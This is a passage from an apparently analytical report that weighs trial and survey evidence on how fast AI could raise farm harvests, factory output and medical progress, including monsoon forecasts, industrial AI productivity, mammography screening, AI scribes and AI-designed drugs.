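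The forecasts combined two AI weather models with a statistical model of what farmers would expect anyway, as Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. In one region, historical dates alone gave a 9% chance that the rains would start in the week after 26 June. Accounting for the fact that they had not started by then raised the chance to 42%. One of the AI models, used alone and uncorrected, was overconfident and did worse than this simple calculation. The combined forecast's errors were about 15% smaller than the statistical model's at one week ahead, and it kept a smaller advantage up to four weeks ahead.

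The 2025 season was a hard test because the rains reached southern India very early and then stalled. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) found in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* that both AI models, started from the weather on 20 May, predicted the nearly three-week dry period that followed across much of central India.

The forecasts' effect on harvests is harder to determine. Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's yields can't show it, because a farmer warned of a possible dry spell may sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a good year. They prefer to measure whether farmers change their decisions. Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025) reports that 31–52% of farmers in phone surveys in two states said they had done so, mostly by changing how they prepared the land or when they sowed.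 Such self-reports are weaker evidence than a trial.

The best trial of a long-range forecast took place in the Indian state of Telangana in 2022. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, randomly divided 250 villages into groups that were offered a forecast, offered insurance or offered neither. The forecast came about 40 days before the rains and correctly predicted an average start. Its effect depended on what farmers had expected:

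- Farmers who had expected an early monsoon, and so a good season, planted 22% less land than similar farmers without the forecast. Their output fell by 25%.
- Farmers who had expected a late monsoon planted 21% more land and spent 31% more on seed, fertiliser, labour and other costs. Their output rose by about 22%, though this could have been chance, and their profits didn't clearly change.

Averaged over all farmers, the forecast had about zero effect on output. Food consumption per person still rose by 7%, apparently because people put their money and time to better use. Heavy floods in July spoiled many crops. Among farmers who reported no flood losses, those who had expected a late monsoon and received the forecast produced 57% more than similar farmers who didn't receive it. This is the largest gain in any of the trials here, but Burlig and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison in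 advance, and those farmers also planted more land.

EPIC, a University of Chicago energy policy institute, reports that the World Bank has cited AI-based forecasts in Telangana that brought some farmers net savings of up to $560. But the forecast in the Telangana trial used a method from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that dates from 2016, before AI models could match conventional weather forecasts. IGC's *How can better monsoon forecasts help farmers in India* attributes the $560 to the farmers who cut back. They planted less and so grew less food, halved their debts, and often earned money from other businesses.

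India expanded its AI forecasting in 2026 with a weather service system that predicts the start of the rains up to four weeks ahead, with an error of about four days, according to Outlook Business' *How AI Could Make India’s Monsoon Forecasts Faster and More Accurate*. But that June was the fifth driest since 1901. By 10 July farmers had sown 16% less land than a year earlier, according to Down To Earth's *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (2026). A forecast can help a farmer wait for rain, but irrigation protects a harvest more directly because it waters the field in the meantime. India's grain output rose in all three weak monsoon years between 2015 and 2025, and *Has India's farm output finally become less dependent on the monsoon?* (Mukherjee, 2026) attributes much of this to irrigation and hardier seed, which took decades to spread.

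### Advice by phone

Advice on fertiliser, pests and drainage has raised harvests a little. In the Indian state of Odisha, researchers gave a free phone service to a randomly chosen group from 13,675 rice farmers. The service sent recorded messages, and local agronomists answered farmers' questions within 48 hours. Precision Development's *Customized Digital Advice Can Help Farmers Reduce Crop Loss* (2025) reports that yields rose by 1.7% and total harvests by 4.1% a season. The extra rice was worth about $39 per farmer.

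The gains were larger in areas hit by short bursts of heavy rain, where harvests rose by 9.4% and farmers could drain their fields or add fertiliser afterwards. The service made no difference in areas hit by a severe river flood. Precision Development helped to run the service and took part in the evaluation, so the evaluation isn't fully independent. The harvest figures come from farmers' own reports, although satellite images broadly supported them.

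An AI could give every farmer individual advice, but it isn't clear that this would help much. Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer (2024), in *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories*, tested individual advice in 257 villages in India and Kenya. Farmers in half the villages could send photographs of their crops to agronomists, who replied with advice about that field. Farmers in the other villages received general messages. After three seasons, yields were no better with individual advice, and farmers didn't find it more relevant. Farmers who read their messages tended to do better with either kind, though they may have been more motivated to begin with.

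These advisers were human, and a very capable AI might notice things they missed. Two trials of an AI adviser called Farmer.Chat will provide better evidence. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate et al., 2025) registers a trial that covers 600 Kenyan villages over two seasons and runs until March 2027. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* describes the other, which covers 317 villages and runs until the end of 2027.

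### Sprayers that recognise weeds

On large farms, AI often comes built into machinery. John Deere's See & Spray uses cameras and machine learning to spray weeds but not the bare ground between them. In a three-year soybean trial at the University of Arkansas, it cut the use of weedkiller on growing crops by 43–59%, as Lovett (2025) reports in *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology*. But on its least sensitive setting, the machine missed so many weeds that the number of weed seeds in the soil grew by 280% a year. A farmer using that setting could save money for a season or two and then face a much worse weed problem.

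These savings don't necessarily produce more food. *Comparing herbicide application methods with See & Spray™ technology in soybean* found savings of 28–62% and slightly less damage to the crop, but no increase in yield. Trials commissioned by John Deere found an average gain of 2 bushels an acre (Robotics and Automation News, 2025), or about 4% of a typical American soybean yield. Both results could be right, since the effect on yield depends on how much the usual spraying harms the crop, but the independent trial is safer to rely on.

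A farm also needs to be big enough to justify buying the machine. According to the US Department of Agriculture, 70% of large crop farms and 52% of midsize ones had self-steering tractors or harvesters in 2023. Only 27% of all American farms used any form of precision farming, which means using data to treat each part of a field or each animal differently, even though such equipment has been on sale since the 1990s. The households in the Telangana trial farmed about 2.5 hectares each, usually in two plots, so they would find a weed-spotting sprayer hard to afford and have little land to use it on.

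### Breeding a new variety

Better seed contributed to most of the historic gains in yield, and no one can develop it between April and December. Breeders cross two plants, grow several generations until the offspring are uniform, test the best of them in many places and then multiply the seed. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines made the cross that led to IR8, the most famous rice of the Green Revolution, in 1962 and released the variety in 1966. Four years was quick, and the tropical climate helped by allowing more than one crop a year.

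AI can help breeders by predicting from plants' DNA which crosses are worth making. Breeders can also grow plants faster. Scientists showed in 2018 that wheat kept under lights for 22 hours a day can go through as many as six generations in a year. Field trials are harder to shorten, because a variety that does well in a wet year may fail in a dry one. Britain requires at least two years of official trials before a company can sell a new wheat. Breeders can replace some extra years of trials by testing in more places, including some in the other hemisphere, but they may still miss a variety's weakness to a disease that is rare in those years.

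Even perfect seed takes time to multiply. Suppose wheat farmers sow 100 kg of seed per hectare and harvest 3 tonnes, so that each kilogram becomes 30. A breeder who starts with one kilogram needs six harvests, or three years at two crops a year, to get the 100,000 tonnes that would sow a million hectares. Maize multiplies several times faster, but farmers may still be slow to buy new seed. Many in Kenya plant maize varieties released more than two decades ago, according to *Does better information drive better seed choices?* (2025).

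### The fastest gains on record

The economist Zvi Griliches published the classic study of how new seed spreads in 1957, using the example of hybrid maize, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines and which yielded roughly 15% more than ordinary maize. In the late 1930s, Iowa's farmers increased the share of their maize land planted with hybrids from 10% to 90% in about four years. This was extremely fast for a farming technology, but it would have raised the state's average yield by only about 3% a year. Farmers in Alabama began about a decade later, partly because seed companies had to breed hybrids for southern conditions and thought the market there less profitable. Griliches found that farmers switched fastest where they had the most to gain.

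India's wheat harvest grew much faster during the Green Revolution. In 1966 the government imported 18,000 tonnes of seed of short, sturdy Mexican wheats, which could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. Production rose 45% in a year, from 11.4 million tonnes in 1966–67 to 16.5 million in 1967–68. Part of this was recovery from two years of drought, and the harvest was only about a third larger than the one before the drought. The harvest took six years, until 1970–71, to nearly double from its pre-drought level, reaching about 24 million tonnes. The sudden gain also followed two decades of preparation, as the plant breeder Norman Borlaug began the breeding work that led to these wheats in Mexico in 1944. Farmers also needed fertiliser, irrigation and government price guarantees.

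The composite could be more realistic if seed of this quality were already in the shops and farmers lacked only good advice. An AI released in April might then produce a jump like India's. But in many poor countries, farmers can't afford the seed and fertiliser they already know about.

### How much could one season bring?

The room to raise yields varies widely by region. Agronomists estimate that farmers in the most productive irrigated regions already get about 80% of what their crops could yield in that climate. Perfect advice could therefore raise their harvests by 25% at most, and getting the last of that increase usually costs more than the extra grain is worth. Many African maize farmers get less than a quarter of their potential yield, so doubling their harvest is physically possible with existing seed.

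Malawi's 2006 harvest came close to the composite's. The government had started subsidising improved maize seed and fertiliser, the rains were good, and the official harvest rose from about 1.2 million tonnes to 2.6 million in a year. But drought had ruined the 2005 crop, and the 2006 harvest was only slightly larger than the one in 2000. Some researchers also think the official figures were too high.

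A doubled harvest in several countries at once would cause problems, because people don't eat twice as much bread when it is cheap, and silos and lorries have limited capacity. After good harvests in 2000 and 2001, maize prices in Ethiopia collapsed and some farmers left their crop in the fields.

The trials suggest that a very good AI adviser could plausibly raise harvests by 5–10% in its first year on farms that had little advice before. This range is higher than the 4% average gain in Odisha to allow for an AI that is better than human advisers. Smallholders grow about 30% of the world's food, according to Burlig and colleagues, so a 10% gain on all their farms would raise world output by about 3%. Large farms might add another percentage point or two, mostly by losing less to weeds, pests and bad timing. Even that gain would require the AI to arrive before planting, farmers to act on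 its advice at once, shops to stock enough affordable seed and fertiliser, and the weather to be no worse than usual.

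## Evidence from manufacturing

Factories don't have to wait for a growing season, so an engineer can load a new production schedule on Monday and count the extra goods by Friday. How much AI could achieve between April and December depends largely on whether it improves existing machines or requires new ones.

| Use of AI | How it raises output | What the factory needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Machines wait less between jobs | Existing machines, accurate records |
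| Fault prediction | Fewer breakdowns | Existing machines, often with extra sensors |
| Inspection | Fewer faulty goods | Cameras on the existing line |
| Product design | Fewer parts, simpler assembly | New moulds and tools, sometimes a new line |
| Robots for varied work | Machines run for more hours per worker | Robots and a rearranged line |

A factory could start on the first three within weeks, but their gains are limited. Suppose a line makes sellable goods for 75% of its scheduled hours and loses the rest to breakdowns, waiting and faulty products. An AI that removed all of these losses would raise output by a third.

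Tripling output with the same staff, as in the composite, would probably mean running machines for longer. A plant that works one eight-hour shift leaves its machines idle for 16 hours a day, so robots that could tend them overnight might triple its output without a new building. Steel mills and chip factories already run day and night, so they would gain much less. Any plant that tripled its output would also need three times the materials from its suppliers.

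Refitting or building a factory takes longer. Denain and Rivière estimate six to ten months to refit an American car plant, so a refit that began on the day of the April release would finish between October and February, leaving at most two or three months of production before the end of the year. A new factory in the West would usually take two years or more.

### American factories that adopted AI

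The most detailed study of AI in factories is *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with the US Census Bureau on a mandatory survey of about 28,500 plants for 2021, which asked whether plants used AI for tasks such as scheduling, quality control and maintenance, and whether they had technologies such as machine vision. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and tracked the survivors' growth until 2021. The data all predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how factories absorb a new technology than of what AI can do in 2026.

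Only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, and McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that a plant's earlier productivity didn't predict whether it would use AI. When plant managers were asked what had prevented or delayed AI, 43% named cost, 28% said they had found no use for it, and only 1% named uncertainty about regulations or standards. This somewhat supports Christiano's expectation that factories would be freer than hospitals to adopt AI.

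The researchers combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use and compared plants whose scores differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread. The plants that used more AI had TFP about 1.3% lower than otherwise similar plants. Within the same firms, a similar increase in AI use between 2012 and 2017 was associated with TFP about 2% lower.

These comparisons could hide a larger loss if well-run plants adopt AI first. McElheran and colleagues therefore compared plants by whether their managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers did not name it used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations, and produced about 6% less per worker. If AI caused that whole difference, an increase in AI use of a full standard deviation, about 12 times as large, would cut output per worker by 54%. The same method gives a 44% loss of TFP.

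Any other difference between the two groups of plants would also be multiplied by 12. For example, managers who overrate their staff's knowledge of AI may run plants badly in other ways. The researchers tested for this in workshops that make one-off products and in firms with a single plant. In both groups, the answer about expertise made no clear difference to AI use or productivity. These results are reassuring but don't rule out the problem. An earlier version of the paper put the loss at around 60 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*.

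McElheran and colleagues apply the 44% loss only to the roughly 3% of plants in their sample that adopted AI because they happened to have the skills. For the average adopter, a loss of 1–2% is a better estimate.

Among firms still in business in 2021, those that used AI by 2017 had grown faster. For each standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by about 0.8% over the four years, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5%. Revenue per worker rose by only 0.3%, though the gain was nearer 2% among young firms. If the 0.3% gain and the earlier 2% loss were directly comparable, the average adopter would have recovered less than a fifth of its loss by 2021. However, the two figures measure productivity in slightly different ways, and leaving out firms that closed makes the recovery look better. The study therefore gives stronger evidence of the initial loss than of the later gain.

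### The productivity J-curve

This fall and later rise is called the *productivity J-curve*, after the shape of its graph. The usual explanation is that firms invest in reorganisation that official statistics don't count as output.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 machines a week, and their firm assigns ten of them to redesign the production line around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten workers are producing something valuable. If the new line lets 100 workers make 120 machines, statisticians will record a 33% rise from 90, but the real improvement over the old line is 20%. Measured productivity is too low during the reorganisation, so its growth afterwards is too high.

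McElheran and colleagues think much of the loss they found was real. Plants that adopted AI built up more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. An AI that adjusts a production line may also reduce output by trying worse settings before it finds better ones.

The losses came mainly from plants more than 25 years old. After adopting AI, these plants dropped some of the routines that had made them productive, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The researchers estimate that this explains roughly half of the older plants' loss. Counting reorganisation as investment would not remove this part of the loss from the statistics, because the plants had given up useful routines.

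Once one plant has solved these problems, others may be able to copy it. Output per worker seemed to be about 40% higher in plants that used little AI themselves when other plants in the same firm adopted it. This estimate and the 44% loss rely on the same answers about expertise, so they are equally uncertain. A very capable AI might shorten the J-curve by planning the reorganisation, though people would still have to move the machines and learn the new jobs.

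### Electric motors

The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. Around 1900, electric motors still provided only about 5% of factories' mechanical power, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half (David 1990). By 1929 their share was nearly 80% (David and Wright 2003).

Steam-powered factories drove their machines through long shafts and belts. When they first adopted electric motors, many owners kept most of this equipment and used each motor to turn a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. This was cheap, but the machines still had to stand near the shafts. In the 1920s, more firms gave every machine its own motor, which let them build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved straight through. Few firms had done this earlier because their old plants still worked and weren't worth replacing.

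The gains from electrifying factories came mostly from the new layout. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that energy made up only 0.5–3% of production costs, whereas moving materials took more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill.

Manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, when growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. Electricity was only part of the reason. David and Wright also credit the end of mass immigration from Europe, which raised wages and encouraged firms to train workers and keep them longer. Damron cites estimates that electricity accounted for between a quarter and half of the decade's growth. Output per hour grew by about 5.1% a year, a rate at which it would take 22 years to triple.

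Other economists think David's account exaggerates how hard it was for factories to change. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little, in counties near to and far from early hydroelectric plants. Where cheap power was available, productivity rose and firms reorganised within about a decade. The data can't show the timing more precisely, because most come from censuses ten years apart. The gains looked slow nationally because most places had to wait for cheap electricity.

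Damron's records of individual factories in North Carolina support parts of both accounts. The share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to switch, so access to electricity mattered. But factories with water power switched less often than those with steam, probably because they had already spent heavily on water power. Corporations switched more often than partnerships or individual owners, who may have found it harder to raise money.

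A factory can get AI software over the internet on the day of its release, so the software avoids the delay that Fiszbein and colleagues emphasise. Robots are more like electric motors, because someone has to make, deliver and install them.

### The latest official figures

American manufacturing shows no sign of a boom. Its labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary official figures reported by The Tribune (2026). Productivity rose at a 2.2% rate in durable goods, such as cars and machinery, and fell at a 1.7% rate in nondurable goods, such as food and chemicals.

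No revision had appeared by 5 December. One could easily change the picture for the quarter, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the second-quarter figure from 1.9% to 2.4%. The longer record is more reliable:

| Period | Growth in manufacturing labour productivity, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1987 | 2.1% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 0.1% |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 0.5% |

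Output per hour has grown a little faster since 2019, but at 0.5% a year it would take about 140 years to double. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, has published an article on whether official figures undercount the sector's progress. They might, for example, if statisticians treated a better product as a more expensive one. But an error of one or two percentage points a year could not hide factories tripling their output.

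We can learn little from these figures about how much AI helps the plants that use it. The 2021 survey estimated that plants relied on AI for about 8% of production. If AI made that production 10% more efficient, the sector's productivity would rise by only 0.8%, probably over several years. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, executives in manufacturing and construction credited AI with a gain of about 0.4% in 2025, which is smaller than the revision to the second-quarter growth rate.

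The weak figures are consistent with a J-curve, in which productivity dips before it rises, but also with a technology that never raises productivity much. The best way to tell is to check whether plants that adopted AI several years ago are now pulling ahead. McElheran and colleagues found that they were, but only slightly.

### Robots

Most factory robots are mechanical arms that repeat programmed movements. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, more than half of them in China. It put the total in use at about 4.7 million. The average plant in the American survey had fewer than two robots and about 170 employees.

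Running idle machines overnight would take far more robots. American manufacturers employ over 12 million people, so one robot for every four employees would mean more than three million robots, or nearly six years of worldwide installations at the 2024 rate.

General-purpose robots, which can switch between tasks, are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. In one of the best-known factory trials, the American company Figure said that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The trial showed that a humanoid could keep doing one job on a real production line, but the numbers are the company's own, and the trial did not test whether the robot could quickly switch to a different job. Better AI may also be slow to make robots easier to program, since AI agents didn't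 help the company engineers in the 2026 trial finish more robot-programming tasks.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, about 22 times the 2024 rate for industrial robots and more than 900 times the 2025 rate for humanoids. The low rates so far are consistent with the story, because its boom begins only after a superhuman AI reaches the public in mid-2028. But if factories were still making industrial robots at the 2024 rate then, they would have to double production about every six weeks to reach a million a month by December, compared with about every eight months for the wartime fighter planes.

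## Evidence from health care

A factory manager can count extra goods within a week, but doctors may need years to learn whether their patients are living longer. AI could improve health in three ways, each at its own speed. It can help doctors diagnose and treat people better with existing medicine, which takes little more than software and some changes in how a clinic works. It can do paperwork, which leaves doctors more time for patients. It can also help scientists find new drugs, which is the slowest way because researchers must test each drug on patients. The doctors in the composite scene cure cancers that were fatal a few months earlier, which would probably require new drugs.

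### Reading mammograms

The best evidence on diagnosis comes from a Swedish trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly divided nearly 106,000 women who attended breast screening in 2021 and 2022 into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is usual in Europe. In the other, an AI program marked suspicious areas and sent most X-rays to one radiologist and the riskiest to two.

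Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. In interim results it cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The missed cancers were *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. These were 12% less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but the difference could easily be chance, since the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

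By these figures, radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer turned up in the following two years. Some of the other extra cancers were probably dangerous ones that doctors would otherwise have found later. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding those only leads to unnecessary treatment. Researchers will have to follow the women for much longer to learn whether the AI saved lives. An earlier Swedish trial of mammography itself started in 1977 and first showed a fall in deaths in 1985.

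The interval cancer results were published in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman was screened. A health service that waited for such results before buying any AI program would always be several years behind. It could install newer versions without a new trial, but it would be assuming that they were at least as good as the tested one.

### Diagnosing patients on paper

In October 2026 Microsoft reported much larger gains on simulated cases. Its system, MAI-DxO, is a group of AI agents. Some propose diagnoses, and others choose tests or look for inconsistencies. The system starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) gives the scores.

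| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The doctors could look things up in medical books and on the internet. Without that help they got only 22% of the hard cases right, according to KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO* (2026).

The journal publishes cases because they are unusual, and a generalist who saw one would normally ask a specialist. The emergency cases are more typical, but Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) points out that they include only patients who were admitted to hospital, had an identifiable complaint and received a final diagnosis. Many emergency patients go home the same day, and doctors need to recognise who is well enough to leave.

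The simulation also has no real patients, so MAI-DxO can't examine anyone or notice that a person is struggling to breathe. Another AI answers its questions in writing from the patient's file, and may make up a plausible answer if the file has none. Clinicians checked the diagnoses treated as correct in 71 of the emergency cases and changed 13 of them, so some of the unchecked ones are probably wrong too.

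A correct diagnosis helps only if a treatment exists and the patient gets it in time, which the simulation didn't test. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system directly. The company expects large deployments in 2027.

MAI-DxO beat the doctors by 33 to 47 percentage points, whereas AI improved detection by about 7 points in the Swedish trial. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the Swedish radiologists were specialists doing a familiar task and the AI only assisted them. Microsoft's study is better evidence of what AI could do in 2026, and the Swedish trial is better evidence of what happens when a health service uses it.

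### Taking notes

An *AI scribe* listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. In simulated appointments, scribes cut the time staff spent on notes by 69%, according to *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*. Scribes have saved much less time in real clinics.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a two-month trial with 238 doctors in 14 specialties. Doctors with a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than doctors without a scribe. Doctors with Microsoft's DAX Copilot had no clear saving. Doctors given either scribe used it in only about 30% of visits. If Nabla's whole saving came from those visits, it cut the time spent on their notes by about a third, though doctors may have picked the visits that suited it.

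Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, tested another AI scribe with 66 practitioners in Wisconsin, who typically used it for 71% of their notes. It saved them about 20 minutes a day. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* gives the saving as 30 minutes, probably because that figure includes some faulty readings that Afshar and Baumann removed. With the scribe, 35% of practitioners had high work exhaustion, compared with 56% without it.

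The twenty minutes saved each day would be enough for several more appointments a week, but doctors don't seem to use most of it that way. American clinicians who adopted AI scribes saw about one more patient every two weeks than colleagues who didn't. Practitioners in the Wisconsin trial typically saw 50 patients a week, so this would be a gain of about 1%. The hospital system saved $4.4 million by cutting the number of practitioners who used remote human scribes from 250 to 35.

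The quality of AI-written notes is still a problem. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each note preferred human notes to those from 11 AI scribes in all five test cases, according to HealthDay's *ACP* (2026). In a case of back pain, the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies and found that scribes probably make work feel less demanding, but they found no clear time saving when they combined the two studies that measured it. Most of the evidence comes from volunteers keen to try the tools.

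Better scribes could save much more time. In one study that Gong and colleagues cite, doctors spent 49% of their office day on records and other desk work. An AI that did all of it would let a doctor see up to twice as many patients. That would be a very large gain in places that are short of doctors, though it would not give patients any new treatments.

### From target to approved drug

Scientists developing a new drug first look for a *target*, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease, and then for a *candidate*, a compound that acts on the target and looks safe enough to test. After laboratory and animal tests, phase 1 trials check the candidate's safety in a small group, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs that it helps patients. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people, and a regulator then reviews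 the results.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, calculated how long the stages of human testing took and how often drugs failed in 2011–2020. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the usual time for the first stage.

| Stage | Usual time | Drugs that fail | Time saved by AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a candidate | 3–5 years | | Down to about 18 months for one drug |
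| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1–2 years | | Little evidence |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 48% | Little evidence |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 71% | Little evidence |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 42% | Little evidence |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 9% | Little evidence |

Discovering and developing a drug takes about 16 years, and only about 8% of the drugs that enter phase 1 trials reach patients. Even if AI found candidates instantly, the process would still take about 12 years. Amodei's forecast of roughly tenfold faster progress in biology therefore depends heavily on faster trials.

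AI could have a larger effect by reducing failures. If twice as many drugs passed phase 2, companies would eventually get about twice as many medicines from the same number of candidates, although each would take as long to develop as before. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40% had passed phase 2, but only ten drugs had completed it, too few to show a real improvement on the usual 29%. These early results suggest that AI was good at designing safe molecules, but not necessarily at choosing targets that matter in patients.

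### Two drugs that AI helped to design

Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease gradually scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three to four years. The company took about 18 months to get from target to drug candidate, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

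Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, then gave the drug or a placebo to 71 patients in China for 12 weeks in a phase 2a trial, an early and small kind of phase 2. Lung capacity, measured as the amount of air a patient could force out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in those on placebo, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The result is promising but uncertain, because each of the four groups had only about 18 patients. A benefit at 12 weeks may also fade within a year.

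The phase 3 trial began in September 2026 and will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. The professor leading it expects approval three to four years after it began, if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). AI probably saved about two years at the beginning of a process that will take about ten.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda, is further along. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* calls it AI-designed, but its makers also relied heavily on physics simulations. An approved drug, Sotyktu, already acted on the same target. In two phase 3 trials, 33% and 25% of patients taking zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 1% on placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). In a later trial, more than 2.5 times as many patients had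 clear skin with zasocitinib as with Sotyktu.

Takeda expects a decision from the FDA in the first quarter of 2027. The phase 3 trials began in late 2023, so the last two stages will have taken more than three years, although the drug's effect was obvious after four months. The company also had to recruit nearly 3,000 patients, follow many of them for a year to check safety, and prepare its application.

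### Faster reviews

FDA review is the shortest of the human stages of drug development, although in *AI 2027* the agency is slow to approve a flood of new medicines. Regulators have also been shortening the review. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would cut it from 10–12 months to one or two for selected drugs. The first approval under the scheme came that December, but it was an easy test because doctors had prescribed the drug, an antibiotic, for decades.

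In early 2026 the FDA's leaders said they would normally ask for one large trial before approval, instead of the traditional two. This should save money but may not save much time, because companies often run both trials at once, as Takeda did. The agency also plans to replace some animal tests with computer models and laboratory-grown tissue. China's regulator has promised to decide within 30 working days, half the previous limit, whether trials of certain innovative drugs can begin.

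If reviews took two months instead of 1.3 years, the human stages would shrink from about 10.5 years to a little over nine. The trials would still take most of that time.

Treatments for a single patient can be developed much faster. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a six-month-old baby with a gene-editing therapy they had designed for his mutation. The FDA had approved the application in a week, and the whole project took about six months, less than the composite allows. Blood tests soon suggested that the therapy was helping, but other patients would need their own versions.

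### The fastest treatments on record

Two successes from the Covid-19 pandemic come closest to the composite's pace. Pfizer and BioNTech first gave their vaccine to volunteers in April 2020, and Britain authorised it in early December. They ran stages of testing at the same time, and governments ordered doses before the results were known. The disease was also unusually easy to study because it was spreading so fast. Within a few months, 170 of about 43,000 volunteers caught it, only eight of whom had received the vaccine.

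The other success used an existing drug. The British RECOVERY trial began in March 2020 and by June had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals already stocked, cut deaths among Covid patients on ventilators by about a third. British hospitals could start giving it to patients the day the result was announced.

An AI released in April could achieve something similar by December if it found an unexpected use for a drug that pharmacies already stock. Its developers would not have to design a molecule, build a factory or repeat most of the safety tests. This is probably the most realistic version of the cures in the composite, but it works only if a suitable drug already exists.

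### A cure for a slow disease

Pulmonary fibrosis is a harder test for the composite because it kills over several years. Suppose the AI is released in April 2027 and designs a perfect drug on its first day. The schedule below uses the size and length of rentosertib's phase 3 trial, skips phase 2 and assumes every other step is very quick.

| Step | Time allowed | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Design the drug | One day | April 2027 |
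| Make it and test it on animals | 6 months | October 2027 |
| Check its safety in healthy volunteers | 3 months | January 2028 |
| Recruit 320 patients | 6 months | July 2028 |
| Treat the last patient for 52 weeks | 12 months | July 2029 |
| Analyse the results and review them | 3 months | October 2029 |

By December 2027, when the patients in the composite story have already recovered, only healthy volunteers would have taken the drug. Approval would come two and a half years after the AI's release.

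A trial could show sooner that a drug this good works. If half of untreated patients die within three and a half years, about 15 of the 160 patients on placebo would die by October 2028, compared with almost none of those on the drug. The safety committee would probably stop the trial then and offer everyone the drug, and approval could follow in January 2029. Approval might take a few months longer, because trials often exclude the sickest patients.

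By then doctors would know that the drug saves lives, but not whether it cures the disease, because a drug that only held the disease back for two years would have produced the same result. For many cancers, doctors treat five years without a relapse as a practical sign of a cure. If they used the same rule here, the first patients would reach the five-year mark in January 2033.

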